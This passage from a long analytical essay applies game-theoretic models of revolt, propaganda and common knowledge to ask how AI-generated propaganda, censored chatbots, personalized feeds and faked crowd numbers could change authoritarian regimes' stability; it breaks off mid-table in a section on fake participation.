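Citizens rarely know a regime's exact strength. Each estimates it, perhaps from the number of police on his street or from a cousin in the army, and gets it a little wrong. Suppose citizens attack the regime if their estimates are below some cutoff. For a citizen whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff, the attackers are everyone with a lower estimate than his. He cannot tell how his estimate ranks among the others, so he thinks the share of attackers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

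Let θ* be the strength at which the regime only just falls. It falls if the share of attackers is at least θ*, which for this citizen has a probability of 1 − θ*. He is undecided when that probability equals his cost:

1 − θ* = t, so θ* = 1 − t.

Only regimes weaker than 1 − t now fall. If t is 0.5, regimes with strengths between 0.5 and 1 survive, although their citizens could bring them down. If all strengths from 0 to 1 are equally common, half of the winnable revolts never happen when t is 0.5, and four fifths never happen when t is 0.8. This happens without lies or censorship, even if the citizens' errors are tiny.

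Surveillance therefore also deters people who do not fear the police. If it raises t from 0.5 to 0.6, every regime between 0.4 and 0.5 becomes safe, partly because people who would have accepted the extra risk now expect fewer others to join.

A public signal, which everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees, can bring back both outcomes. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, give the exact condition. Let α be the precision of what citizens know in common and β the precision of their private estimates, where precision is 1 divided by the square of the typical error. There is always a single outcome only if

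β ≥ α²/2π.

If the shared information has a typical error of 0.1, α is 100 and β must be at least about 1,592, so private estimates can have a typical error of no more than about 0.025. If they are less accurate, expectations can again decide the outcome, and a focal point such as an anniversary or a stolen election could tip it. This gives a ruler a reason to keep accurate public signals rare, and feeds tailored to each person might help him do so.

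### Propaganda that everyone expects

Edmond adds a ruler who knows his own strength and can secretly exaggerate it. Citizens get their information from media outlets, which give a weight of r to the truth and 1 − r to pleasing the ruler. If the ruler wants them to add a to his true strength, they report

θ + (1 − r)a.

For example, if a ruler with a strength of 0.3 asks half-reliable outlets to add 0.4, they report his strength as 0.5. Each citizen reads this report with his own error. Edmond's citizens want the truth and understand that the ruler has a motive to lie, so they might seem able to subtract the exaggeration.

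Citizens could see through propaganda if every ruler exaggerated by the same amount. Edmond contrasts the ruler with a worker who tries to impress an employer but does not know his own talent. All such workers make the same effort, so the employer can allow for it. A ruler knows his own strength, and how much he exaggerates depends on it. One who is certain to fall spends nothing on propaganda, since the money would be wasted, and a very strong one has little need to exaggerate. In the version of the model where the cost is proportional to the exaggeration, all the rulers in a middle range inflate their strength to the same level, so a citizen who hears a report at that level cannot tell them apart.

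The result also depends on citizens acting separately. Edmond shows that a single opponent who controlled all of them and had almost exact information could infer the truth from the report, at least if each further exaggeration is harder for the ruler than the last. That opponent would then attack whenever θ was below 1. Separate citizens have different estimates, and each has to guess how far the others will discount what they heard.

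Solving Edmond's equations with t at 0.5, fully compliant media and a unit cost of exaggeration shows how far propaganda can lower the strength a regime needs to survive. Without propaganda, regimes weaker than 0.5 fall. With it, the threshold drops to about 0.27 when citizens' information has a precision of 100, and to about 0.12 at a precision of 1,000. As precision grows without bound, the threshold falls to zero, and every regime that could possibly survive does. More precise information helps the ruler here because it clusters citizens' estimates around the reported strength, so a small exaggeration moves nearly all of them past the cutoff at once.

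### Quantity, reliability and economies of scale

If media outlets become more reliable, the ruler has to push harder for the same effect. When r rises from 0 to 0.5, each unit of reported exaggeration takes him twice as much effort. In the example with a precision of 100, this raises the threshold from about 0.27 to 0.40, and precision would have to rise to 400 to bring it back down.

This is what Edmond means when he concludes that reliability has exactly twice the effect of the quantity of information. He compares equal percentage changes, and he measures reliability by the ruler's cost, 1/(1 − r), instead of by r. On this account, a new technology that increased reliability and quantity by the same percentage would make regimes easier to overthrow.

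Edmond uses the result to distinguish two kinds of information revolution. Radio gave people more information but made it easier for a ruler to control. The Nazi government subsidized cheap sets, and by 1939, 70 percent of German households had one, the highest share in the world at the time. The internet also gave people more information, but it comes from many sources that are harder to control. VK's effect on Russian protests only loosely fits the second kind, since it seems to have come from coordination rather than from reliable information about the regime's strength.

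In the 2011 paper, the quantity and reliability of signals could vary independently. The published article, *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013), lets the ruler's costs rise with the number of signals, since the ruler has to control each one. If the number of signals stays the same and each is precise enough, the regime is still harder to overthrow. But if the number grows, the regime becomes easier to overthrow "unless there are strong economies of scale in information control".

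The 2011 equations give a rough idea of how strong these would have to be. The threshold in the proportional-cost version depends only on precision divided by the square of the ruler's cost. Suppose the number of outlets quadruples, and precision with it. If the ruler must bribe or bully each outlet separately, his cost also quadruples, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 0.27 to 0.40. He is better off than before only if his cost less than doubles. Teams of human censors and editors would probably struggle to keep the increase that small, but a single AI system that writes or checks every outlet's copy might manage it.

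### When propaganda fails

Rulers may spend heavily on propaganda that does not help them stay in power. *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2025) studies a model close to Edmond's and finds that the effect of propaganda depends on how much citizens give up by attacking the regime. If they give up little, the rulers who exaggerate their strength are ones who would have survived anyway, so propaganda does not change which regimes fall. If they give up a moderate amount, propaganda saves some regimes that would have fallen. If they give up a great deal, rulers do not use propaganda.

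Kyriazis and Lou's first result conflicts with Edmond's 2011 paper, in which propaganda also helps when citizens have little to lose by attacking the regime, provided that information is precise enough for rulers to use it. The disagreement matters less as information becomes more precise, because the range of potential losses at which propaganda fails shrinks toward zero. Kyriazis and Lou also conjecture that propaganda always helps if the first small exaggeration takes almost no effort, which is close to what AI offers. Edmond found the opposite under that condition when citizens' information is very poor. Citizens then expect lies and discount what they hear, and the ruler would do better if he could credibly promise to stop lying.

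In one of Edmond's extensions, an opposition also sends messages, lowering citizens' estimates of the regime's strength while the ruler raises them. If the ruler has a three-to-one cost advantage, a surviving ruler shifts estimates three times as far as the opposition does. The opposition's messages make the regime easier to overthrow, but if citizens' information is precise enough, the ruler still does better than if nobody sent any messages.

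Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2026), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, assume instead that citizens believe whatever they hear and that an unknown share of the population attacks no matter what. Neither the regime nor the opposition sends messages when the regime is so weak or so strong that the outcome is certain. Between those extremes, the opposition sends more when it has more to gain, when messages are easier for it to send, and when citizens' information is more precise. When the opposition can send messages more easily, stronger regimes can fall.

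Their abstract concludes that a regime on the brink of collapse sends no propaganda, but in the case they solve in full, with an attack cost of 0.5, both sides send the same positive amount and cancel each other out. They hold the ruler's costs fixed, so their results do not show what happens when AI makes messages cheaper for both sides.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova give the 2020 election in Belarus as a real example of a lie that was too big. Officials announced that President Alexander Lukashenko had won over 80 percent of the vote, and huge protests followed. Voters had some independent idea of how their neighbors had voted, so the figure probably convinced few of them that he was popular.

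### What visible policing reveals

Extra police make attacking more dangerous, which by itself lowers the threshold 1 − t, but citizens can also infer something about a ruler's strength from his decision to send them. In *Signaling in a Global Game*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) show that only rulers of middling strength have a reason to take such a measure. For the weakest, holding on to power is not worth the expense, and the strongest face too small an attack to need it.

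This brings back multiple equilibria, even if citizens' private estimates are almost exact. In one equilibrium, citizens ignore the extra police, so no ruler pays for them and the threshold stays at 1 − t. In others, citizens stay home when the deployment is large enough, so middling rulers pay for one that size and survive. Citizens' expectations determine how large it has to be, and the ruler cannot make them settle on a size that costs him less. Angeletos and colleagues call his position a policy trap.

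Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, finds that no ruler gains when citizens expect a bigger show of force, if citizens' private information is precise. If it is very noisy, weaker rulers lose but some strong ones gain, because a ruler who sends no extra police looks less vulnerable. With t at 0.5 before any extra policing, "very noisy" means that citizens' estimates can be off by more than 0.5 in either direction, which is half the range of strengths where coordination matters.

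Lukyanov suggests that heavy policing can look like a "signal of fear" and invite attack. The effect in his equations is milder. In the equilibria he studies, the extra police end the attack completely, but weaker rulers are worse off because they must pay more for the same result or can no longer afford it. Surveillance software that citizens cannot see would avoid sending a signal, but it would also discourage them less.

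### After a failed revolt

A ruler who survives a revolt has real evidence of strength and does not need to invent any. Angeletos and colleagues extended the basic model so that citizens can attack repeatedly while they gather more private information. After a failed attempt, everyone knows that the regime is strong enough to survive an attack of that size. This makes people less willing to try again, and a large failed revolt discourages them more than a small one. The earlier calculation, which gave challengers a 75 percent chance of success over ten independent attempts, does not include this effect.

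Citizens' prior beliefs also affect whether a regime that survives one revolt is vulnerable to another. Suppose t is 0.5, citizens initially share a belief that the regime's strength is about 1, and both this belief and their private estimates have a precision of 1. The first revolt topples only regimes weaker than about 0.22. As private information improves, the basic threshold of 0.5 becomes relevant again, so regimes between 0.22 and 0.5 are still vulnerable to a second revolt. If citizens had initially believed the regime's strength was about zero, the first revolt would have toppled every regime below 0.78, and any that survived would have been safe afterward.

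Propaganda that makes a ruler look invincible can delay a revolt without removing the danger. In this model, a regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts. Quiet periods, when no attack is possible, alternate with tense periods, when a large attack could happen but might not. A small change in what people know might move a government that had been stable for years into a tense period.

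### Where AI enters the models

These models were not built with chatbots in mind, so the effects in the table are inferences from how each use of AI would change the models' quantities.

| Use of AI | What changes | Likely effect on the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Writing propaganda | Exaggeration costs less | Helps, though less if the opposition's costs fall too |
| Flooding | Private estimates become noisier | Helps if people already think he is strong, hurts if they think he is weak |
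| Tailored persuasion | Attacking seems costlier, or each message shifts estimates further | Helps |
| Censored chatbots | Information becomes less reliable (lower r) and easier to control at scale | Helps, especially if most people rely on a few of them |
| Independent chatbots | Citizens gain sources the ruler cannot influence | Usually hurts, but possibly by little |

In the simplest case, AI makes text cheaper to produce. If it halves the ruler's cost in the proportional-cost version of Edmond's model, it helps him as much as a fourfold increase in precision. But a ruler who already employs thousands of writers may already have had enough text. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova 2026), a review of recent research, describes a study by Denis Stukal and colleagues of bots that tweeted about the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The bots amplified stories from state-affiliated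 television channels. Copying the same story a million times increases the number of messages without giving citizens a million separate pieces of evidence.

Flooding buries unwelcome information under large amounts of other material, so the information remains available but is hard to find or trust. Talgatova takes the term from Molly Roberts, who distinguishes it from two other methods of censorship, fear and friction. Fear relies on punishment, so it raises t. Friction makes information slower or harder to reach, which cuts people off from sources the ruler does not control. AI should help rulers most with flooding, since it can produce huge amounts of material varied enough to look like the work of many people.

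Noise may help or hurt the ruler, depending on what citizens already believe. In the simplest global game, the threshold 1 − t doesn't depend on how accurate private estimates are. Noise matters when citizens share a prior belief, because they fall back on it when they can't trust other information. In the example where citizens initially think the regime's strength is about 1, reducing the precision of private estimates from 100 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.48 to 0.22. If they initially think it is about zero, the same reduction raises the threshold from 0.52 to 0.78. Flooding should therefore help an established ruler with a reputation for strength, but could be dangerous for one who has just lost a war.

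Flooding can also undermine propaganda. The ruler in Edmond's model benefits when citizens' estimates cluster around an inflated report, and noise spreads those estimates out. If a government floods social media with contradictory rumors, its own claims of strength may convince fewer people. This could be a reason to use the two methods at different times, flooding in the days after a scandal and sending clear messages the rest of the year.

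Tailored persuasion is harder to assess because experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion of a policy or a candidate. In these models, a citizen who despises the ruler may still stay home because he thinks the ruler is strong. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI can change people's estimates of a ruler's strength, or whether people whose estimates changed then stayed away from a protest. A tailored message might also raise t directly, for example by telling a nurse that protesters in her profession had lost their licenses.

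Tailoring propaganda to each person may also have a disadvantage for the ruler. Edmond compared propaganda that affects citizens' private information with propaganda that affects a signal they all share. In his numerical examples, the ruler gained relatively more from the shared signal. A tailored message may be more convincing to the person who receives it, but the ruler loses the advantage of a broadcast that everybody knows everybody heard.

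### Chatbots as the source people consult

A censored chatbot could be more like radio in the 1930s than like the internet. It gives clear answers to millions of people, and a government can influence it through one company. In Edmond's terms, it provides precise information with low reliability, the combination that helps a ruler most. Manipulating it also has strong economies of scale, because changing one model's instructions changes its answers to everyone.

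China already has such systems. Its rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. This is good evidence that r is low for some political questions. It doesn't show that people use chatbots to judge whether a protest would succeed, or that they protest less as a result.

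Some censorship would probably happen without an order. Talgatova describes research on private media companies in Russia that removed advertisements criticizing the regime or calling for mobilization, without explicit instructions from the state. An AI company that risks losing its license has a similar motive to be too careful. She also cites a study of China's open court database, from which officials had selectively deleted criminal cases. A model trained on records like these could give a misleading picture of the courts even without instructions to do so.

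When a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject, the user learns that the subject is sensitive, much as a citizen learns something from extra police. A fluent answer that leaves out last week's strikes doesn't reveal that the subject is sensitive. As models improve, a government can replace refusals with such answers, which are closer to the hidden manipulation in Edmond's model.

*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) examines the most a ruler could gain if he could commit in advance to any policy about what citizens learn. Most governments cannot do this, since officials improvise and citizens know it. A chatbot's instructions might come closer to such a commitment, but only if people knew the instructions and believed that nobody would secretly change them.

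Access to an uncensored model would help citizens less than one might expect. In another of Edmond's extensions, some outlets always tell the truth, but citizens still pay attention to the manipulated ones because even a biased report contains some information about the regime's strength. In one example, the truthful outlets supplied five times as much precision as the others, yet the threshold hardly moved and the ruler still benefited from propaganda. Edmond calls these examples only suggestive. Propaganda stops working if truthful information is precise enough, but the threshold then returns only to 1 − t, so half of the winnable revolts still do not happen when t is 0.5.

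People also have to want the uncensored source. Talgatova notes that alternative information is often available in autocracies but that people may not look for it, perhaps because they do not think the official version is biased. A foreign chatbot that requires special software and a foreign phone number will mostly attract people who already distrust the government. The citizens whose estimates are close to the cutoff, and whose choices would decide a revolt, may keep using the convenient domestic one.

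## Do personalized feeds destroy common knowledge?

When a whole city watches the same broadcast, each viewer learns the news and knows that the others have heard it too. Someone who sees the same video in a personalized feed can't be sure that others have seen it. Some writers think this makes revolt much harder, because people need to know what others know in order to coordinate.

### Why rituals and broadcasts work

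Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, illustrates the point with two colleagues on a crowded bus. A friend on the sidewalk calls to them to get off for a drink, and each wants to go only if the other does. If one colleague hears the call but cannot see whether the other did, he stays on. He may stay on even if he saw her look up, because she may not know that he heard it too. The same doubt can arise at every further level of what each knows about the other's knowledge, so Chwe thinks people need common knowledge of a message as well as the message itself.

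In his view, public ceremonies exist largely to create common knowledge. People in an inward-facing circle can see one another paying attention. Someone who hears a phrase repeated knows that others have probably heard it too. Rulers and challengers both need such occasions, since people are more willing to support either side when others do.

Shared visibility can also be dangerous for those in charge. At Stateville prison in Illinois, which follows Bentham's round design, the guard in the central tower could see every prisoner, but every prisoner could also see when the guard's back was turned. The warden therefore posted guards elsewhere too. If prisoners had overpowered the guard in the tower, all the others would have seen it at once and known that everyone else had too.

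Some of Chwe's evidence comes from American television. Advertisers paid more per viewer for slots on popular shows, and the companies most willing to do so sold products that people want more when others want them too. He admits that beer dominated his small sample of such products.

*Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes a more direct test by the political scientist Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. An audio soap opera opposing violence against women had no significant effect on people who listened at home on CD, but it changed attitudes when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The program was the same each time, so the difference must have come from how people heard it. However, people at a meeting may also have influenced one another by talking, and a change in attitudes may not lead to protest.

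### Four people who each need three

*Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) models people who tell their neighbors in a network how many participants they need before they will join. Each person joins only if certain that enough others will. For example, suppose Anna, Boris, Clara and David are each willing to join a protest of at least three people, including themselves.

First suppose the four form a square, with Anna and Clara at opposite corners. Each of them talks only to Boris and David. Anna knows that she, Boris and David would all join a protest of three. But Boris talks to Clara, not David, and Anna doesn't know whether Clara is willing. If Clara would never protest, Boris would know of only one willing person besides himself, and he would stay home. Anna can't rule this out, so she can't count on Boris or, for the same reason, on David. All four reason this way,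 so nobody goes, although each knows that enough people are willing.

With one link moved, Anna, Boris and Clara all talk to one another, and David talks only to Clara. Anna knows that Boris and Clara each need three participants, and she knows that they know this about each other, so all three go. David, who knows only about Clara, stays home. Both networks have four links, but the second contains a clique, a group in which everyone talks to everyone else. If all four people formed a clique, which takes six links, all four would go.

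Such knowledge could have let the riot spread in Granovetter's second crowd, where it ended after one broken window. Two people in that crowd would each join once two others were rioting. If they know this about each other, they can join together, since the instigator and the other person make up the two rioters each of them needs. That makes three rioters, so the person with a threshold of 3 joins, and soon all hundred are rioting. Chwe concludes that simple bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is.

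The same reasoning helps explain a puzzle about friendship. News travels faster through weak links, between acquaintances, than through strong links, between close friends, because an acquaintance's friends are mostly strangers to you. Chwe compares two thirty-person networks in which each person hears from three others. After four rounds of passing news along, a person has heard from about a third of the group through strong links, but from almost everyone through weak ones. Yet when the sociologist Doug McAdam studied volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign in Mississippi, he found that a strong link to another potential volunteer was associated with taking part, but a weak link was not. Close friends' friends tend to know one another, so strong links tend to form cliques.

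In Chwe's simulations, strong links work better when people need only a few others to join them, and weak links work better when they need many. A group chat among friends may therefore be enough for a small, risky act such as hanging a banner. Someone who will march only with tens of thousands of others has to learn whether strangers will march too, and most people now depend on a feed for that.

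### Why private confirmations don't add up

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives a reason to doubt that people could make up for a missing public signal by confirming everything privately.

Imagine two organizers in different towns. A march will succeed only if the army has left the area and both towns march, and marching alone would hurt an organizer more than a joint success would help. The army is usually there, and only the first organizer can see whether it has left. If it has, her computer emails the second organizer. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

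If the second organizer receives nothing, he concludes that the army is probably still there, and he stays home. If the first organizer sends one email and gets no reply, either her email got lost (a 1 percent chance) or it arrived and his reply got lost (0.99 × 0.01, or a 0.99 percent chance). Given that she got no reply, there is a 50.25 percent chance that he never received her email and is staying home, so she stays home too. If he received her email but no confirmation of his reply, he faces the same calculation about her, and the same reasoning applies however many emails get through. Neither town marches, even though an average of 99 emails arrive before one gets lost.

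Real organizers would surely march after far fewer confirmations, and Rubinstein himself treats the result as a paradox. It arises partly because one organizer always learns things before the other. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If the mediator emails both organizers and each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, an organizer who receives her email can be 99 percent sure that the other received his, so both can march without sending any confirmations. A series of small meetings may not work as well. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

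People can receive a message on private screens and still coordinate if they know that others received it too, as with an emergency alert sent to a million phones. Viewers of a recommended video usually don't know who else was shown it.

People may also act without certainty. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes a large grid in which each person knows the views of four neighbors, and no three people are all neighbors of one another. The country is equally likely to be mostly against the government, with 80 percent of people willing to revolt, or mostly for it, with 20 percent willing. Willing people join if they see at least a 40 percent chance that half the population will. A willing person with two willing neighbors can work out that there is an 80 percent chance that the country is against the government. If it is, about 78 percent of the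 population will be willing and have at least two willing neighbors, so a successful revolt is possible without any announcement.

This weakens the argument that revolt needs a shared broadcast. But everyone in the model knows what the two possible countries look like and how likely each is, and knows that everyone else knows this too. People lack that background knowledge under preference falsification. Where they have long hidden their views, a few frank neighbors may just seem unusual.

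### Anniversaries, stolen elections and deaths in custody

Even people who are sure that others want to protest have to agree on when and where. Without a leader, they can use what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, which is a date, place or event that each person expects the others to choose. Chwe repeats an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which two friends get separated in the subway. The day before, one had told the other a story about people who lost each other in the same way and met again at Charles Street, so both friends go there. The story can help them meet even if it is false and neither of them believes it.

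An anniversary gives protesters a date to gather. Hong Kong's democracy movement marched every July 1, and people in Leipzig in 1989 knew to come on Mondays. But the police also know the date, so security around Tiananmen Square tightens before every June 4.

A stolen election comes with less warning. Millions of people hear the false result on the same evening, and each knows that the others have heard it. Voters can also learn from the announcement that many others feel cheated, as in Russia in 2011 and Belarus in 2020.

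A death in custody comes without warning. Iran's "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022. A funeral gives people a time and place to gather, and the authorities cannot easily forbid them to mourn. In the Iranian revolution, mourners gathered on the fortieth day after the police killed protesters. When the police killed some of the mourners, people knew to gather again forty days later.

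All of these depend on people learning of the event at about the same time and expecting that others have too. If feeds show the death to people in different weeks, or only to some people, it is much less useful as a focal point.

### The claim about personalized feeds

Murat Ova, an independent researcher, makes a strong version of the claim. He assumes that when media are personalized, there is "no public signal correlated with aggregate discontent". Work on global games by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, and later by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, showed that private signals alone leave a single outcome. Ova applies this result and concludes that a million people could hold the same grievance "separately, forever", without anyone having planned it.

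The mathematics is sound but predates Ova's paper, so his contribution depends on whether his assumption is true. He also overstates what follows from that assumption when he writes that only "extreme" conditions would then produce a successful revolt. In the earlier example with an attack cost of 0.5, half of the winnable revolts still succeed.

The assumption seems more plausible for private chatbot answers than for feeds, where a reader can at least see other people's comments under a post.

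An obvious objection is that feeds often show the same event to millions of people within hours. Ova cites Chwe's book in support of his claim, but in 2015 Chwe called Facebook and Twitter "prime common knowledge generators". He and his colleagues had surveyed 876 of the roughly half a million people who marched for immigrants' rights in Los Angeles on May 1, 2006, and only 19 percent had found out about the march through the internet. He thought social media had since made it much easier for a potential marcher to know that others knew about it. Ova and Chwe may have different feeds in mind. In 2015 people mostly saw posts from friends and accounts they had chosen to follow, and mutual friends could see each other's comments. An app like TikTok mostly recommends videos by strangers to viewers who don't know one another.

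View counts and lists of trending topics restore some common knowledge. If a video of a protest shows two million views, everyone who watches it can see that number and knows that other viewers see it too. The count is therefore a public signal, at least if people believe the views are real. But viewers can learn little from it about where the others are. In a country of 100 million people, two million views would mean only about 20,000 in a city of a million if they were evenly spread, and they could all be somewhere else. Ova similarly says that feeds hide "the denominator", meaning who else is seeing the same thing.

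He also responds to the studies in which VK and mobile phones increased protest. Those studies measured connectivity, or how easily people can reach one another, whereas his claim is about curation, the replacement of shared content with tailored content. The distinction is fair, but it means those studies don't support him either. Ova accepts that theory cannot settle which effect is larger.

People in a street crowd can all see it, and no feed can personalize what they see. Ova agrees, and argues that the uprisings of 2019 to 2024, including those in Chile, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, happened where public squares briefly created the common knowledge that media no longer create. This makes the claim that feeds destroy common knowledge hard to test. The first people in those squares had personalized feeds like everyone else, yet they still gathered. Feeds might still prevent many first crowds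 from forming, but a list of uprisings that did happen cannot show that.

### What people see, and what they think others see

There is little direct evidence, but a recent experiment with AI search goes against the idea that AI leaves people with less in common. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 people who searched the *Washington Post* website in October and November 2024. Some saw ordinary search results, and others also saw an AI answer that drew on up to five articles. Those shown AI answers consumed 69 percent more information on the most widely read topics, and the share of readers who saw anything on those topics rose from 37 to 55 percent.

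The increase came from the answers themselves, which Lee and colleagues counted as consumed when they appeared on the screen. The share was slightly lower with AI than without it when only opened articles were counted. All the participants searched a single newspaper's archive. A chatbot that tailors its answers to each user could have a different effect.

Personalized recommendations seem to have the opposite effect. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a randomized test on a news site in which the articles recommended to readers through personalization were less popular than those recommended to the control group, and readers explored a broader range of articles each day. Two readers would therefore probably have fewer articles in common, although popularity is only an indirect measure of that.

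*Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (Price, 2026) describes an experiment which found that X's algorithmic feed amplified activist content and showed users less from news organizations. This could hurt challengers, because users see less of a source that many of them shared, or help them, because users see more from the people most likely to call a protest.

None of these studies measured what people thought others had seen, which matters most for common knowledge. The closest evidence is in *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026), where some users of the Chinese app Xiaohongshu described its feeds as keeping different social circles apart, so that a large change in the app's audience would not reach everyone's screen. At least some people, then, do not expect others to see what they see. But these comments cannot show how common the belief is or whether it affects what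 people do. The claim that personalization destroys common knowledge is a reasonable hypothesis that has barely been tested directly so far.

### What censors remove

Rulers have long tried to stop people from learning together. Chwe notes that the law in the American South forbade gatherings of five or more slaves without a white observer. The best evidence on modern censorship comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could read them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors removed about 13 percent, mostly within a day.

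The researchers identified 87 bursts of discussion and the event behind each one. They compared the share of posts that censors removed during a burst with the share removed on the same topic at other times. For events with the potential for collective action, such as protests or the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, the share was 27 percentage points higher on average during the burst. For government policies it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. Censors were no more likely to remove posts that harshly criticized the government than other posts. During bursts about events with collective action potential, they removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it.

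One of the most heavily censored events was nonpolitical. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, crowds in Zhejiang province rushed to buy iodized salt because of a rumor that it protected people from radiation. Censors also removed every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist with a record of organizing people, from a local website, even though the central government backed him.

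This pattern fits Chwe's theory well. A thousand posts about the same death might suggest a time or place to act, while a thousand separate complaints about food prices show only that people are unhappy. *Dilemma of Criticism* describes a rival explanation, that the Party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations overlap because a large protest also threatens legitimacy, but the salt rumor is hard to explain as a threat to legitimacy. The study could not observe posts that software blocked before publication or that people never dared to write. Its data also predate Xi Jinping's rule, so censors may tolerate less criticism now.

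In 2011 censorship was largely manual. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin now scan text, images and video in real time and can block material before it spreads. His example is a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the kind of ceremony Chwe studies. During the live broadcast, microphones picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. One WeChat user joked to a colleague about immortality. The message stayed on his computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

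AI hasn't made this control complete. Discussion of the remark spiked on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, and Law notes that people still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

The new methods are hard to notice, which may matter as much as their speed. In 2011 a deleted page often carried a notice saying it had been deleted, which revealed that the subject was sensitive, just as a chatbot's refusal does. The WeChat user's colleague could not know that anything was missing. In the mediator example, an organizer who received the email could be 99 percent sure that the other had too. If a censor silently blocks 60 percent of such emails at random, she can be only 40 percent sure. She would be just as doubtful if she merely believed that the censor did this, even if every email got through.

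Personalized feeds make censorship harder to notice. When a television station drops a story, no viewer sees it, and those who know about the event can tell that it is missing. People expect their feeds to differ, so someone who never comes across a protest video cannot tell whether a censor buried it or the software ranked it low based on her interests. A government that controls the platform can still put its own announcement at the top of every feed and tell users that everyone is being shown it.

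## Do crowd numbers still mean anything when participants can be faked?

A view count or a photograph of a full square helps people coordinate only if they believe the people behind it are real. Software can now produce fake comments, accounts and pictures of marches for almost nothing. Rulers and challengers both use numbers to show support, so both could lose if everyone stops believing the numbers.

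### What a crowd tells people

Clicking "like" on a complaint takes a second and shows little about how much someone cares. Marching takes an evening and may end in arrest, so people with mild complaints stay home. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is informative because people without the trait it shows would find it too burdensome.

In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) worked out what a leader can learn from the size of a protest when citizens know he is watching. Some extremists protest regardless of what they know about the government, to push him toward their side. Other citizens free ride. The leader allows for both behaviors and still learns something from the turnout.

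Suppose 1,000 people in a town might protest. A hundred are extremists who always march. The other 900 are moderates who march only if officials have treated them badly. That has happened to 60 percent of the moderates if the regime is bad and 20 percent if it is tolerable, so turnout is 640 under a bad regime and 280 under a tolerable one. Because the extremists march in both cases, observers learn about the regime only from how many moderates join them. Expectations also matter, since a crowd of 280 would reassure the government if everyone had expected 640.

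Lohmann's main case is East Germany. In June 1953, half a million people rebelled there and the state crushed the revolt. Mass demonstrations did not return until the autumn of 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row.

| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| September 25 | 5,000 |
| October 2 | up to 20,000 |
| October 9 | 70,000 |
| October 23 | 250,000 |
| November 6 | more than 300,000 |

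The first two figures come from the web pages *September 25, 1989* and *October 2, 1989* of the Museum in der Runden Ecke in Leipzig. The next two come from *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, a page in the online archive German History in Documents and Images. The last comes from Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997).

A crowd of 5,000 could have consisted largely of committed dissidents, but the 70,000 people who marched past massive security forces in Leipzig on October 9 had to include many with ordinary lives and a lot to lose. Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, cites survey research which found that organized opposition groups had very little success getting others to protest. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, argues that the marches made public what many people had known privately about the regime, and that the regime could not survive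 this. The Berlin Wall fell a few days after the largest march. Leipzig's 42 demonstrations continued into 1991 but faded as people had less to learn from them.

Turnout is still an imperfect measure of discontent. In one of Lohmann's examples, a regime falls if at least three of ten people revolt. Each person knows their own cost of revolting, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of victory. The example has three equilibria: nobody revolts, each person has about a 4 percent chance of revolting, or each has about a 28 percent chance. Grievances are the same in all three, so low turnout may show only that people expected others to stay home.

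Lohmann used this example against the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who thought East Germans had marched because they overestimated their own influence. Opp replied that her assumptions were unrealistic and that surveys from 1990 supported him. She had already objected that people aren't rewarded for answering surveys accurately, and that these respondents knew the revolution had succeeded.

### How cheap fakes change the odds

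Public comments on proposed American regulations make a convenient example. According to Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, the number of comments on a rule rarely reaches 100,000. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20 percent chance that discontent with a rule is high, which is odds of 1 to 4. If discontent is high, there is a 50 percent chance that 100,000 messages arrive. If it is low, the chance is 1 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, he multiplies his initial odds by the ratio of these two chances:

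1/4 × 0.50/0.01 = 12.5.

Odds of 12.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 93 percent, so the messages nearly settle the question.

Now let f be the chance that somebody generates 100,000 fake messages, whatever the public thinks. The observer then sees 100,000 messages with probability 0.50 + 0.50f if discontent is high and 0.01 + 0.99f if it is low.

| Chance of fakes (f) | Ratio of the two chances | Observer's belief that discontent is high |
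|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 93% |
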